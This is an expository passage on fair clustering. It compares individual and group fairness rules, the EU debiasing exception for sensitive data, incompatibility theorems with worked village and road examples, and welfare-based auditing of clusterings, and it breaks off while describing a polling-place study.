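An expected number may differ from the actual one. Suppose a cluster has 50 applicants, each with a 40% probability of being a woman, so the expected number of women is 20. If the probabilities are correct and the applicants' genders are independent, the actual number will usually be between 13 and 27, or 26% to 54% of the cluster.

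The rule is also useless if the probabilities carry no information about individuals. If the analyst knows only that 40% of all applicants are women and gives everyone that probability, the expected share of women is 40% in every cluster, however the applicants are grouped, even if the clustering separates all the men from all the women.

Systematically wrong probabilities cause a different problem. A model that infers sex from career gaps will mistake many women without gaps for men, and the algorithm will then balance people with and without gaps instead of women and men. Kenfack and colleagues warn that incorrect estimates of group membership can do more harm than good. Inferring someone's religion or ethnicity may also be more intrusive than asking for it.

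Some later methods tolerate wrong labels better. In simulations from *Fair Clustering via Hierarchical Fair-Dirichlet Process* (2023), each person kept the correct label with a probability of 70%, 80% or 90% and otherwise got the wrong one. A fully probabilistic method, which repeatedly draws new labels while it searches for clusters, achieved substantially better fairness scores than the method of Esmaeili and colleagues.

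*Robust Fair Clustering with Group Membership Uncertainty Sets* (Duppala, Luque and colleagues, 2024) gives guarantees for the worst case instead of the average. The analyst supplies a few parameters that describe how unreliable the labels are, and can trade protection against errors for clustering quality. More protection can lower quality because allowing for more errors requires a stricter rule on the recorded labels. For example, to be sure that women make up at least 30% of a cluster of 50 when up to three of its labels may be wrong, at least 18 members (36%) must be labelled as women.

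A distance-only rule needs a defensible metric but no group labels, whereas group fairness with uncertain labels needs a defensible estimate of who belongs to which group, and its user must still name the groups and set their bounds. Of the two, only group fairness with uncertain labels is designed to control group proportions.

### What European law allows

European Union law restricts the use of many sensitive attributes but also prohibits discrimination, which is hard to detect without them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to process "special categories" of personal data only in specified circumstances. These categories, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, cover racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership, genetic and certain biometric data, health, and sex life or sexual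 orientation. They do not include sex or age, so an employer who counts the men and women in each cluster must follow the ordinary rules on personal data but does not need the special exception that counting by ethnicity would require.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 created such an exception for detecting and correcting bias, originally in Article 10(5). It applied only to providers, the organisations that develop AI systems, and only if their systems were in the Act's "high-risk" category. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) explains that Article 10 also obliges these providers to examine their data sets for biases. The IAPP article *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* gives two examples of the original limits. A bank developing AI for mortgage decisions could presumably use the exception, but a dating app could not because dating apps are not high-risk.

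The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted Article 10(5) and inserted a broader exception as Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems (deployers), as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The dating app could therefore rely on it if it met the conditions. For these additional organisations, the processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

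Everyone who uses the exception must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- Technical measures limit the reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
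- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Article 4a permits this use of sensitive data but does not require the additional organisations to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have that duty under Article 10, although the 2026 amendments postponed the requirements for these systems. According to the amending regulation, the exception is meant to be available before those requirements apply so that providers can prepare.

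These conditions suit an occasional audit better than routine group-fair clustering. An employer could use applicants' ethnicity to check whether its clusters are segregated, correct the metric and then delete the data. To enforce proportional representation, the employer would need every applicant's ethnicity each time it clusters new applications, which is harder to reconcile with prompt deletion. The ban on access by other parties may also make it hard to share the data with an outside auditor.

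A distance-only check gives the same result however ethnicity is distributed over the clusters, so it cannot detect ethnic bias in their make-up. This relabelling argument suggests that an organisation using a distance-only rule may still need ethnic data, and that the rule therefore does not exclude it from the exception.

The rules on personal data may change again. EU member states agreed their position on a separate data omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The omnibus is still a proposal, but it would make personal data easier to use for training AI.

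## Where the two kinds of fairness conflict, and when both can be met

Whether individual fairness and group fairness conflict depends on the data. Kleindessner and colleagues show this with four people at positions 0, 1, 7 and 8 on a line. The only way to split them into two clusters that satisfies average-distance fairness is {0, 1} and {7, 8}. This clustering is perfectly balanced if the people at 0 and 7 form one group and the people at 1 and 8 the other, because each cluster then has one member of each group. If the people at 0 and 1 instead form one group and the people at 7 and 8 the other, each cluster contains only one group and the balance is zero.

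The distances are the same in both cases, but the groups are arranged differently along the line. When they are interspersed, keeping similar people together also mixes the groups. When each group occupies its own part of the line, doing so separates the groups, and no clustering satisfies both rules.

In the second case, every balanced clustering treats everyone unfairly. For example, if 0 shares a cluster with 7 and 1 with 8, the person at 1 is 7 away from the other member of her cluster but only 3.5 on average from the other cluster. The violation shrinks as clusters grow. If 50 red people are at one spot and 50 blue people are at another, a distance *L* away, and each cluster contains 25 of each colour, everyone's average distance is 25*L*/49 to the rest of their own cluster and 25*L*/50 to the other cluster, a ratio of about 1.02. The ratio is close to 1 because average-distance fairness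 only compares clusters with one another, and these two are nearly identical. An analyst who tolerates a violation of about 2% can therefore meet both rules, although everyone is still far from half of their own cluster.

On real data, a group rule may not harm individual fairness. Kleindessner and colleagues ran k-center on US census records and required half the centres to be women. The resulting clusterings came slightly closer to average-distance fairness than those of ordinary k-center.

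### Rules that no clustering can satisfy together

Other conflicts are much harder to ease. Dickerson and colleagues proved in 2023 that three distance-based rules are *incompatible* with rules on group proportions and diverse centres, meaning that on some data no clustering meets both kinds of rule. The table shows how many centres their proofs require.

| Rule | Incompatible with proportions in every cluster | Incompatible with diverse centres |
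| --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbourhood fairness | 2 or more centres | 3 or more centres |
| Social fairness | 2 or more centres | 3 or more centres |
| Proportional fairness | 5 or more centres | 3 or more centres |

The theorems show that the conflicts remain under any finite fairness factor for neighbourhood and proportional fairness, and under any finite multiple of the lowest possible cost for social fairness. The conflicts in the middle column remain even if clusters may also miss the bounds on group shares by a number of people proportional to the average cluster size.

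The proof for neighbourhood fairness uses data like these. Four villages of 50 people each lie 10 km apart, and everyone in a village lives at the same spot. Everyone is red in two of the villages and blue in the other two. The task is to place four centres so that each cluster is half red and half blue.

1. Here *n*/*k* is 50, so each person's neighbourhood radius only has to take in their own village. It is therefore zero.
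2. Any finite multiple of zero is zero, so neighbourhood fairness requires a centre for everyone in their own village. Each village then forms its own cluster, and each cluster has only one colour.
3. In any clustering, at least one cluster has 50 or more people. Even if clusters may miss their targets by 24 people, this cluster needs at least one person of each colour.
4. Somebody must therefore go to a centre in another village, which breaks neighbourhood fairness.

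For an odd number of centres, Dickerson and colleagues add a village that is half red and half blue. The same example works for social fairness. With a centre in every village, both groups have an average distance of zero, so any clustering that assigns someone to a centre outside their village has an average distance infinitely many times the minimum for at least one group.

Proportional fairness needs a different proof because it protects only sets of at least *n*/*k* people. In this example, 400 blue people live in one region, 400 red people live in another region far away, and there are eight centres, so any 100 people may object. The centres in at least one region, say the blue one, must together serve at least 400 people. If every cluster must be half red, at least 200 red people travel there. A centre in their own region would be much closer for all of them, so they have a valid objection.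 Even if each cluster may miss its target by 11 people, at least 112 red people still travel, which is enough for a valid objection.

These 200 travellers are a quarter of the population, which is more than *n*/*k* when there are five or more centres. With only two centres, 400 people would have to object together. One centre in each region could then serve half of each colour, making 200 red and 200 blue people travel. If everyone in a region lives at practically the same spot, this clustering meets both rules, because no single new site would suit all 400 travellers.

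### Assigned centre or nearest centre

The middle column of the table depends on whether a person's distance is measured to the nearest centre or to the one they are assigned to. Jung and colleagues, who proposed neighbourhood fairness, use the nearest centre. Dickerson and colleagues define the rule with the assigned centre, and although one line of their proof uses the nearest centre, the argument works only with the assigned one.

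The conflict disappears if neighbourhood fairness is measured by each person's distance to the nearest centre, even when that person is assigned to another one. In the example of the four villages, a planner can put a centre in each village and assign 25 red and 25 blue people to every centre. Everyone lives next to a centre, so the fairness factor is 1, and every cluster has exactly the right proportions. The same approach works on any data because neighbourhood fairness restricts only where the centres are, and the proportional rule restricts only who is assigned to each. An analyst can choose the centres first and then spread each group evenly over them. This also works for social fairness and proportional fairness if they use the nearest centre.

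The choice between the two measures depends on whether people can use a centre other than the one they are assigned to. If anyone may walk into the nearest clinic, distance to the nearest clinic is the sensible measure, but people will then ignore assignments to clinics farther away, and the planned proportions will not hold. If a school authority allocates places, or a recruiter judges every applicant by the representative of her cluster, a closer centre is no use to someone assigned elsewhere, so distance to the assigned centre is the sensible measure. Group proportions usually matter in cases of this second kind, where the theorem applies.

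The incompatibility with diverse centres does not depend on this choice. In the earlier example of two blue towns and a third that is half red and half green, requiring a centre of each colour leaves one blue town without a centre, so its residents are far from even the nearest one.

### Distances and headcounts

Social fairness is a group rule that requires everyone's group label to check, while neighbourhood fairness needs no labels, yet both conflict with group proportions on the same data. The conflict is therefore partly between rules that use distances and rules that only count people. Dickerson and colleagues call proportional representation and diverse centres "distance-agnostic". They also note that in all their examples, the ordinary k-center solution satisfies neighbourhood fairness, social fairness and proportional fairness together.

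The two counting rules are compatible with each other, apart from rounding. To prove this, Dickerson and colleagues pick centres that meet the quotas and split each group as evenly as possible among them. When a group does not divide evenly, the leftover people go to the next centres in rotation. With four centres and 15 blue, 14 red and 9 green people, this gives the following clusters:

| | Centre 1 | Centre 2 | Centre 3 | Centre 4 |
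| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Red | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Green | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The rotation keeps the cluster sizes within one person of each other, and no cluster misses a bound by more than two people. Because it ignores distances, it may send people very far when used on a whole data set. Dickerson and colleagues therefore apply it inside clusters that already have the right proportions. When a standard algorithm is used to find those clusters, the longest distance is at most six times the minimum possible under both rules.

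### When similar odds for individuals imply similar odds for groups

Dwork and colleagues asked when their own rule, which gives similar people similar odds, also gives two groups similar odds. The answer depends on the *earthmover distance* between the groups. For groups of equal size, this is the smallest average distance one can get by pairing each member of one group with a member of the other. For any two groups *S* and *T*, and any outcome,

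$$\bigl|\Pr(\text{outcome}\mid S)-\Pr(\text{outcome}\mid T)\bigr|\ \le\ d_{EM}(S,T)$$

This is because, under the rule, two people's chances differ by no more than the distance between them. In the best pairing, the average difference in chances is therefore no more than the average distance, which is the earthmover distance. If no two people are more than 1 apart, this bound can't be tightened, because some way of assigning chances satisfies the rule and reaches it.

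In the example of four people at 0, 1, 7 and 8, we can divide all distances by 8 so that the largest is 1. For the mixed groups, the best pairing is 0 with 1 and 7 with 8, so the earthmover distance is 1/8 and the groups' chances of any outcome can differ by at most 12.5 percentage points. For the separated groups, the distance is 7/8 and the chances can differ by at most 87.5 points. The groups differ by exactly these amounts if each person's probability of joining the right-hand cluster is their position divided by 8, which satisfies the rule.

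Anderson and colleagues prove a similar result for their method of clustering with random assignment. The expected number of members of group *G* in a cluster differs from the group's proportional share by at most

$$|G|\cdot d_{EM}(G,\text{everyone})$$

In their tests the actual imbalance was close to this limit. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of clusters grows. If 400 of 1,000 applicants are women and the earthmover distance is 0.05, the limit is 20 people. A proportional share of women in a cluster with an expected size of 100 would be 40, so the limit allows an expected number between 20 and 60. With 100 clusters of ten, the same limit allows any number of women in a cluster.

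Calculating the earthmover distance requires group labels, but an organisation can do it once, before any clustering, and then use a rule that needs no labels. The calculation also tests the metric. In the earlier example of four job applicants, giving career gaps no weight reduced the distance between men and women to zero, so any rule based on similar odds would have treated the sexes equally. A large distance indicates that some feature separates the groups, and someone then has to decide whether it should count.

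### Similar treatment within each group

If the groups are far apart, meeting both rules may make the clustering useless. Anderson and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Dwork and colleagues. In a version with 1,000 people, 100 of them from a minority, the people live in two distant towns with a cluster centre in each.

| | Town 1 | Town 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 450 | 450 |
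| Minority | 100 | 0 |

Each cluster should be 10% minority. Under individual fairness, everyone in a town must have nearly the same odds, because they live so close together. Let *p* be the chance that a resident of town 1 goes to centre 1, and *q* the chance for a resident of town 2. Centre 1 then expects 100*p* minority members and 450*p* + 450*q* others. For the minority to make up 10%, the second number must be nine times the first:

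$$450p+450q=900p\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q=p$$

Residents of both towns must therefore have the same odds, as if the clustering did not use where they live. Whatever *p* is, at least 450 people are expected to travel to the other town.

Anderson and colleagues avoid this by requiring similar odds only within each group. Majority members can then stay in their own town, while each minority member has a 50% chance of being sent to either centre. Each centre gets 450 majority members and, on average, 50 minority members. Only about 50 people travel, but all of them belong to the minority. A minority resident of town 1 has a 50% chance of having to travel, while her next-door neighbour from the majority never does. The original rule was meant to prevent this kind of difference.

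Dwork and colleagues propose a similar relaxation for classification, which they call "fair affirmative action". They match each minority member with majority members, keeping the matches as close as possible while covering the whole majority evenly. Each minority member then gets the average odds of her matches. This gives the two groups nearly equal odds overall and preserves similar treatment within each group. Between groups, the average violation of similar treatment is no larger than the average distance between matched members. They relax the requirement partly because distances between members of different groups may be less reliable than distances within a group. This can be true of a metric for talent, but not of physical distance, which is equally reliable for everyone.

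Individual fairness without group fairness can also harm a minority. Dwork and colleagues imagine a lender that wants no minority customers and knows that nearly everyone in the minority belongs to one small cluster. The lender shows everyone in that cluster a hostile advertisement. This treats similar people similarly, but it drives away almost the whole minority while keeping most of the majority.

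Anderson and colleagues add the group bounds to the linear program from their individually fair method. They show that a solution exists exactly when each group's share of the whole data lies within its bounds. When it does, giving everyone the same odds of assignment to each cluster satisfies both kinds of fairness in expectation, but the resulting clustering may be too poor to be useful. A single random assignment may also miss the group bounds.

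In tests on small samples, the combined method's objective value was at most 6% above a lower bound on the best combined solution. That lower bound was up to 1.5 times the objective value of ordinary k-means. Anderson and colleagues also tested the method of Bera and colleagues, which enforces only group fairness. With four or more clusters, it violated at least a quarter of the individual fairness constraints, and the violations increased with the number of clusters.

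### Mixed districts that ignore each resident's group

A weaker idea of individual fairness makes exact agreement possible. Ryzhov, Carlsson and Zhu (2025), in *Individual and group fairness in geographical partitioning*, count an assignment as individually fair if it depends on where people live and not on their group. If *Y* is the facility, *X* the location and *Z* the group, their two requirements are

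$$P(Y\mid X,Z)=P(Y\mid X)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(Y\mid Z)=P(Y)$$

When a region is divided into districts, each served by one facility, individual fairness means that people at the same address go to the same facility whatever their ethnicity. Group fairness means that every facility serves the same mix of people as the whole region. Dvoretzky and colleagues proved in 1951 that one can always divide a region into districts that satisfy both, for any number of groups and facilities. Their proof did not show how to find these districts, but Ryzhov and colleagues find the ones with the lowest average travel cost.

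A 20 km road shows what such districts can look like. Red people live evenly along the first 10 km and blue people along the rest, with schools at kilometres 5 and 15. If everyone goes to the nearest school, the average trip is 2.5 km and each school has only one colour. The fair division with the shortest average trip gives the first school the stretches from 0 to 5 and from 10 to 15, and the second school the rest. Both schools are then half red and half blue, and nobody's colour affects their own assignment, but the average trip doubles to 5 km. A child living just past kilometre 5 is next door to one school but has to travel almost 10 km to the other.

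This does not contradict the theorem about the four villages, because the definition does not guarantee anyone a short journey. It also allows a boundary between close neighbours, but it rules out explicit use of a person's group. Ryzhov and colleagues note that people have successfully challenged such use in American courts.

Their algorithm gives each facility one weight for every group. For each location, it averages each facility's weights according to each group's share of the population there, adds the travel cost, and picks the facility with the lowest total. To achieve group fairness in this setting, a planner needs census figures on where the groups live, but not the ethnicity of any particular household.

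Ryzhov and colleagues tested the method on part of Los Angeles, with 78 school district offices and seven demographic groups. Requiring equal shares increased travel times significantly for every group, including the disadvantaged ones. Minimising squared travel times shortened the longest journeys, and using fewer groups reduced travel times for everyone. They suggest that for some groups the burden of enforcing fair representation may outweigh the benefit. They also argue that a distant school may have better resources, and that mixed districts might reduce segregation in the long run, but their model includes neither effect.

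### Nearby centres with group quotas

Some researchers add demographic data directly to neighbourhood fairness. *Facility Location for Fair and Equitable Query Results* looks for a set of representatives in which everyone has a representative who is close by the standards of the local density, and each group supplies a set number of representatives. Sternbach and Cohen, in *Fair Facility Location for Socially Equitable Representation*, also require representatives to resemble the community they represent in the relevant attribute. This addresses a weakness of requiring only a diverse set of representatives, which does not control whom each one represents.

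By the theorem on diverse centres, the first two conditions cannot always both hold. A small change to Jung and colleagues' greedy algorithm shows that they can when the groups live close enough to each other. The algorithm chooses people whose neighbourhood balls do not overlap and places a centre at the middle of each ball, but the planner could instead place it at anyone inside the ball. If person *i* was within 2 NR(*i*) of the middle, moving the centre adds at most the ball's radius to their distance from it. That radius is no larger than NR(*i*), so everyone still has a centre within three times their neighbourhood radius.

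If every ball contains members of every group, the planner can choose centres from whichever groups the quotas require and place any remaining centres wherever suitable people live. Meeting the quotas then weakens the guarantee from a factor of 2 to a factor of 3. In the three-town example, segregation again makes the rules conflict, because the blue towns contain nobody red or green.

The third condition is easy to meet in a segregated town, where any local representative belongs to the local group. It is harder to meet where the groups are mixed, since a single representative cannot belong to all of them. So in areas where a planner can more easily meet the quotas, it may be harder to find representatives who resemble their communities.

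### The best group-fair predictions

*On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) proves a different kind of incompatibility theorem, for supervised learning. It considers the most accurate predictions that satisfy statistical parity. If the original predictions do not satisfy parity and a further assumption holds, these adjusted predictions violate individual fairness: for any fixed *K*, some pair of people receive outcomes that differ by more than *K* times the distance between them.

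For example, women's scores on a test are spread evenly between 50 and 70, and men's between 60 and 80, with equal numbers of each. The adjustment that gives both sexes the same distribution with the smallest total squared change raises every woman's score by 5 points and lowers every man's by 5. A woman and a man who both scored 65 now have 70 and 60. If the metric uses only the original test scores, the distance between them is zero, so no constant multiple of that distance can allow the 10-point difference in their adjusted scores.

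The theorem applies only to the best predictions that satisfy parity. Giving everyone the same score satisfies both kinds of fairness, as does giving everyone the same odds in clustering. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, conclude from work of this kind that under common conditions the two are compatible only in trivial cases. That conclusion is too strong for clustering, because in the mixed version of the four-person example, the only clustering that satisfies average-distance fairness is nontrivial and also satisfies exact proportions.

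### A conflict of measures or of principles

Benítez-Peña and colleagues think these incompatibilities reflect deeper disagreements about what matters most in a fair society. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues the opposite. He describes an employer who adjusts a model that favours men. A man who is no longer invited to an interview then complains that women with very similar qualifications were invited. The man appeals to individual fairness and the employer to group fairness, so the two seem to conflict.

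Binns thinks measures of group and individual fairness can express the same concern with equality rather than different principles, and that they conflict only when people apply them without explaining their assumptions. He regards individual fairness as a special case of group fairness, because a model that satisfies it treats everyone with the same recorded features alike rather than as unique individuals. To resolve a conflict, the employer should ask what caused the difference between the sexes and which measure suits that cause.

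Binns's argument fits the employer example well. Suppose the women's recorded qualifications are lower because they had fewer opportunities. The employer can then correct the metric, as Dwork and colleagues suggest, by looking for the closest alternative that makes the earthmover distance between the two groups small. Treating similar individuals similarly under that metric also gives the groups similar odds. If the women had the same opportunities as the men and the qualifications matter for the job, the case for equal shares is weaker. In both cases, the apparent conflict is largely a disagreement about facts and about which differences the employer should count as relevant.

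The theorems of Dickerson and colleagues are harder to explain in this way. When the distances are kilometres between villages, they involve no prejudice that a better metric could correct. Residents have good reason to want a short journey and may also have good reason to want a school with pupils of both colours, but they cannot have both if the villages are segregated. Binns does not claim to cover this case, because he writes about supervised models whose predictions lead to better or worse outcomes for people.

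Even here, the theorems support part of his view. A planner who cared only about groups could face the same problem, because keeping the worst-off group's average journey close to the shortest possible (social fairness) is also incompatible with equal shares in every school. The conflict comes from where people live, not from one side being "individual" and the other "group". The planner has to decide how much extra travel a mixed school is worth.

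## Checking whether a fair result helps the people in it

How much extra travel a mixed school is worth depends on what pupils gain from a short journey and from mixed company, and no fairness rule measures that. A clustering can satisfy its rule and still leave nearly everyone worse off. Someone who has to judge a finished result can ask five questions, in this order:

1. What decision follows from the result?
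2. Does a person gain from being near a centre, from what happens to their cluster, or from who else is in it?
3. Does the fairness rule protect that gain?
4. Who became worse off when the algorithm enforced the rule?
5. If the rule protects individuals, do gaps between groups remain?

The order matters because nobody can say what a person gains from joining cluster 7 before knowing what will happen to cluster 7.

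### Start with the decision

In facility location, the result is itself the decision, since the clinics open and people travel to them. In data analysis, clustering is usually an early step. In a 2024 critique, Dickerson and colleagues describe an analyst who inspects the clusters and then removes outliers, collects more data on one cluster, or fits a separate prediction model to each. They argue that the effects of a fair clustering remain unknown until someone specifies these later steps. For example, a simple model can work well within a cluster because its members are alike, but a proportional representation constraint may group very different people together, and the model may then predict poorly for many of them.

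Knowing the decision can also allow a looser rule. In the job-shortlisting case, where only the final shortlist has to be balanced, Deepak P suggests two alternatives to balancing every cluster. One is to cluster the remaining applications again after each decision, with a target adjusted for the shortlist so far. The other is to link clusters that deviate in opposite directions and have the recruiter give them the same verdict. If 40% of applicants are women, a cluster of 50 with 30 women could be linked to a cluster of 50 with 10. The drawback of linking is that the recruiter may like one cluster's representative application and dislike the other's.

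Proportions may also matter more for some decisions than for others. Deepak P suggests that people might tolerate one ethnicity making up 90% of a top grade band more readily than 90% of a group of failed students.

### Fair stages can add up to an unfair process

Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that a series of individually fair decisions may not be individually fair as a whole, so checking each decision separately is not enough. Suppose two students are 0.1 apart under the similarity metric, and every college has a 20% chance of admitting one and a 10% chance of admitting the other. Each college is individually fair because the two chances differ by no more than the distance between the students. But if both students apply to five colleges that decide independently, their chances of getting at least one place are 67% and 41%, a difference of 26 percentage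 points.

Unrelated tasks can interfere with each other too. For example, a website may have room for only one advertisement, and a seller of household goods may outbid an employer whenever both bid. The employer bids for each of two equally qualified people 50% of the time. The seller bids for the first person 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, which is fair by the seller's metric because the two people have different shopping habits. The first person then sees the job advertisement 10% of the time, and the second sees it 40% of the time.

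Group statistics may not expose the problem. Suppose the seller mainly wants to reach new mothers, and the employer notices that too few women see its advertisement. The employer bids more for women until the numbers for both sexes match. Dwork and Ilvento point out that the extra advertisements go to women without young children, while the seller still outbids the employer for the mothers. A count by sex would not reveal this, and the employer may not be allowed to record who is a parent.

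In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) give an example that closely resembles clustering. A company divides people into groups in any way it likes and picks one group at random. A manager then promotes everyone in that group if it is a certain favoured group, and no one otherwise. An auditor who examines the two stages separately finds nothing wrong, because everyone has the same chance of being selected and all members of the selected group are treated alike. Yet if two nearly identical people are in different groups, one may have a chance of promotion and the other none. One remedy is to give similar people similar chances of being placed in each kind of group, much as Anderson and colleagues' method does for clusters.

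### What a person gains from a clustering

Dickerson and colleagues write the *utility* of person *j*, meaning how well off the clustering leaves them, as

$$u_j(S,\varphi)=f_j\bigl(d(j,\varphi(j)),\,L(\varphi,j)\bigr)$$

The first input to the utility function *f* is a person's distance to their assigned centre. The second, *L*, is the outcome attached to the cluster, such as the quality of a school or the pay of jobs advertised to its members. This outcome can depend on who else is in the cluster. For example, pupils may benefit from a mixed school. For a given outcome, utility falls as the distance grows, and *f* can differ from person to person. A group's welfare is the average utility of its members.

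Most fairness rules protect only part of this.

| A person gains from | Example | Rule that fits | What the rule leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A centre close by | Clinics | Neighbourhood fairness, or social fairness for group averages | One group may get all the worse clinics |
| The cluster's outcome | Shortlisting | Proportional representation constraint | A representative may suit some members badly |
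| The mix of people | Schools | Proportional representation constraint | Journeys may be very long |
| Being with similar people | Coupons for each cluster | Average-distance fairness | Clusters may separate the groups |

When people gain from more than one of these, a single rule can serve them badly. Dickerson and colleagues prove this with a map of two regions, very far apart, that have equal numbers of red and blue people and four centres between them. In the first region the colours live far from each other, and people in mixed clusters would be at least 7*r* from their centres on average, where *r* is some fixed distance. In the second region mixed clusters are possible with nobody more than 2*r* from a centre. Clusters of one colour can bring everyone in the first region to within *r*, and nobody anywhere can be closer than that. Each person's utility is

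$$u_j=\bigl(3r-d(j,\varphi(j))\bigr)+3r\cdot\text{balance of }j\text{'s cluster}$$

so a perfectly balanced cluster is worth as much to a person as a journey shorter by 3*r*.

| Approach | First region | Second region | Average for each group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal proportions everywhere | at most 3*r* − 7*r* + 3*r* = −*r* | at most 3*r* − *r* + 3*r* = 5*r* | at most 2*r* |
| Social fairness | at most 3*r* − *r* = 2*r* | at most 3*r* − *r* = 2*r* | at most 2*r* |
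| Maximising the worse-off group's welfare | 3*r* − *r* = 2*r* | at least 3*r* − 2*r* + 3*r* = 4*r* | at least 3*r* |

Requiring equal proportions makes people in the first region travel too far. Social fairness measures only distance, so it produces clusters of one colour even where mixing would add little travel. Maximising welfare mixes the colours in the second region and leaves them separate in the first.

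The result depends on how much people value a mixed cluster. If perfect balance is worth *w* instead of 3*r*, equal proportions give at most *w* − *r*, social fairness still gives at most 2*r*, and the combined solution gives at least (3*r* + *w*)/2. The combined solution is therefore guaranteed to be best only if *w* is between *r* and 5*r*. Below that range, people care so little about the mix that separate clusters may be just as good, and above it, mixing everywhere may be just as good. An auditor who wants to apply the theorem to real schools needs a rough estimate of *w*, which no clustering algorithm can provide.

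The critique contained no algorithm. Zhang, Esmaeili and Morgenstern (2025), in *Welfare-Centric Clustering*, supplied one, using a group's average *disutility*, which should be low:

$$D_h=\frac{1}{|C^h|}\Bigl(\lambda\sum_{j\in C^h}d(j,\varphi(j))^p+(1-\lambda)\sum_i|C_i|\,\nu(h,i)\Bigr)$$

*ν*(*h*, *i*) is the amount by which group *h*'s share of cluster *i* falls outside its bounds. If the target for women is exactly 40%, a cluster of 50 with 45 women is off by 0.5 and adds 25 to the second sum. The algorithm minimises either the highest disutility of any group or the sum over groups. It first chooses centres by distance alone, using a socially fair method for the first objective and a weighted one for the second. It then assigns people to the centres with a linear program and rounds the result. For k-median, the value is at most (2 + α) times the optimum, plus a term that is tiny when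 people greatly outnumber clusters. α is the approximation factor of the method that chose the centres.

With λ at 0.5, the version that optimises for the worst-off group beat ordinary k-means, social fairness and an earlier method on three data sets. The version that optimises the sum only matched the earlier method. These comparisons use the disutility formula as the score, which favours methods designed for it. The formula also adds distances to shares, so measuring in metres instead of kilometres changes the result unless λ changes too. An auditor should ask who chose λ and the distance scale, and why.

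### Who bears the cost

The price of fairness compares total costs, so it can be modest even when a few people lose a lot. In a simplified version of an example by Dickerson and colleagues, 500 red people live at kilometre 0 of a straight road, 450 blue people at kilometre 1 and 50 blue people at kilometre 101. The two centres must be at people's homes. Ordinary k-means puts one centre at kilometre 101, and nobody is more than 1 km from a centre.

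If every cluster must now be half red and half blue, the 50 distant blue people have to share a cluster with red people. The assignment that minimises the k-means objective sends them to a centre at kilometre 1, 100 km away. The average distance rises by 9 to 10 km for blue people and by at most 1 km for red people.

If an analyst then flags the 5% of people farthest from their assigned centres as outliers, the list consists of exactly these 50 people. All of them are blue, and in the ordinary clustering each had a centre at their own location. Using the distance to the *nearest* centre would not help, because the fair solution has no centre near them. Dickerson and colleagues suggest running outlier detection on an ordinary clustering instead.

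The opposite mistake can happen with equitable clustering, which limits how much farther a person can be from their assigned centre than similar people are from theirs. Suppose 495 people live at one spot, 495 at another 100 km away, and ten people 20 km beyond the second spot. If there is a centre at each of the two spots and everyone goes to the nearest one, only the ten have to travel, so they stand out. But if everybody counts as similar and nobody may be more than twice as far from their centre as anyone else, the best solution sends each side to the other side's centre. Most people then travel 100 km and the ten travel 120 km, so the ten no longer stand out.

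The same rule can also send everyone to a single centre that is far from most of them. Suppose five people live at kilometres 0, 1, 50, 99 and 100, and three centres can be placed at their homes. Ordinary k-center keeps everyone within 1 km of a centre. Now the rule is applied, with the two people at each end counted as similar to each other and the factor again set to 2. As with the two couples earlier, a pair can use a nearby centre only if both of their homes have one, so the two pairs would need four centres. One optimal k-center solution under the rule therefore sends all five people to kilometre 50. Putting two of the centres at one pair's homes would spare that pair the journey, but the longest distance would still be 50 km, so the two solutions are equally good under the k-center objective.

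In less contrived data, Deepak P expects the harm to fall mainly on people at the edges of clusters. A fair version of k-means tends to reassign people who are nearly as close to another centre. For instance, if most applicants have either no career break or a long one, the algorithm will probably move those with a medium break, who may gain or lose by it. With fairlets, the people who lose out are those with nobody from the other group nearby, because the algorithm pairs them with someone quite unlike them. Papers normally report how far a method falls short of its fairness target, but Deepak P complains that they do not report which people the shortfall affects.

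An auditor can check quite easily whether a fair clustering helps the people in it by running an ordinary clustering with the same number of centres and comparing each person's distance to their centre in the two results. The people whose distances increase most are worth examining individually, and breaking the changes down by group shows whether one group is worse off while the others benefit.

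### Polling places in Florida and North Carolina

Dickerson and colleagues single out *Measuring and mitigating voting access disparities* (Abbasi, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) as a thorough practical application of fair clustering. The study used the voter rolls of Florida and North Carolina, which list every registered voter's address and race, to measure how far voters lived from their polling places in the 2020 election. It covered 11.8 million voters in Florida and 5.3 million in North Carolina, excluding those whose addresses could not be located on a map.

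Abbasi and colleagues first found that the answer depends on the metric. By raw distance, white voters in Florida were worse off: the median white voter lived 0.92 miles from a polling place and the median Black voter 0.66 miles. Because distances of every kind are longer in rural areas, they also tried two adjustments. When they divided each voter's distance by the distance to the nearest school or library, the medians were 1.09 for white voters, 1.24 for Black voters and 1.26 for Hispanic voters. When they divided instead by the typical distance to other voters in the precinct, white and Black voters both had a median of 1.02. They prefer the first adjustment, partly because people in a large apartment building live very close to other voters without being close to anything else. In North Carolina, the first adjustment left only a small gap, 1.01 against 1.05.

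They then had algorithms choose new sites from schools, libraries and existing polling places. One algorithm used social fairness, with races as the groups. Another used k-center, which ignores race and tries to ensure that no single voter is too far away. They also ran k-center with a cap on each site's load, at 1.5 times the average number of voters in the version shown here for Florida:

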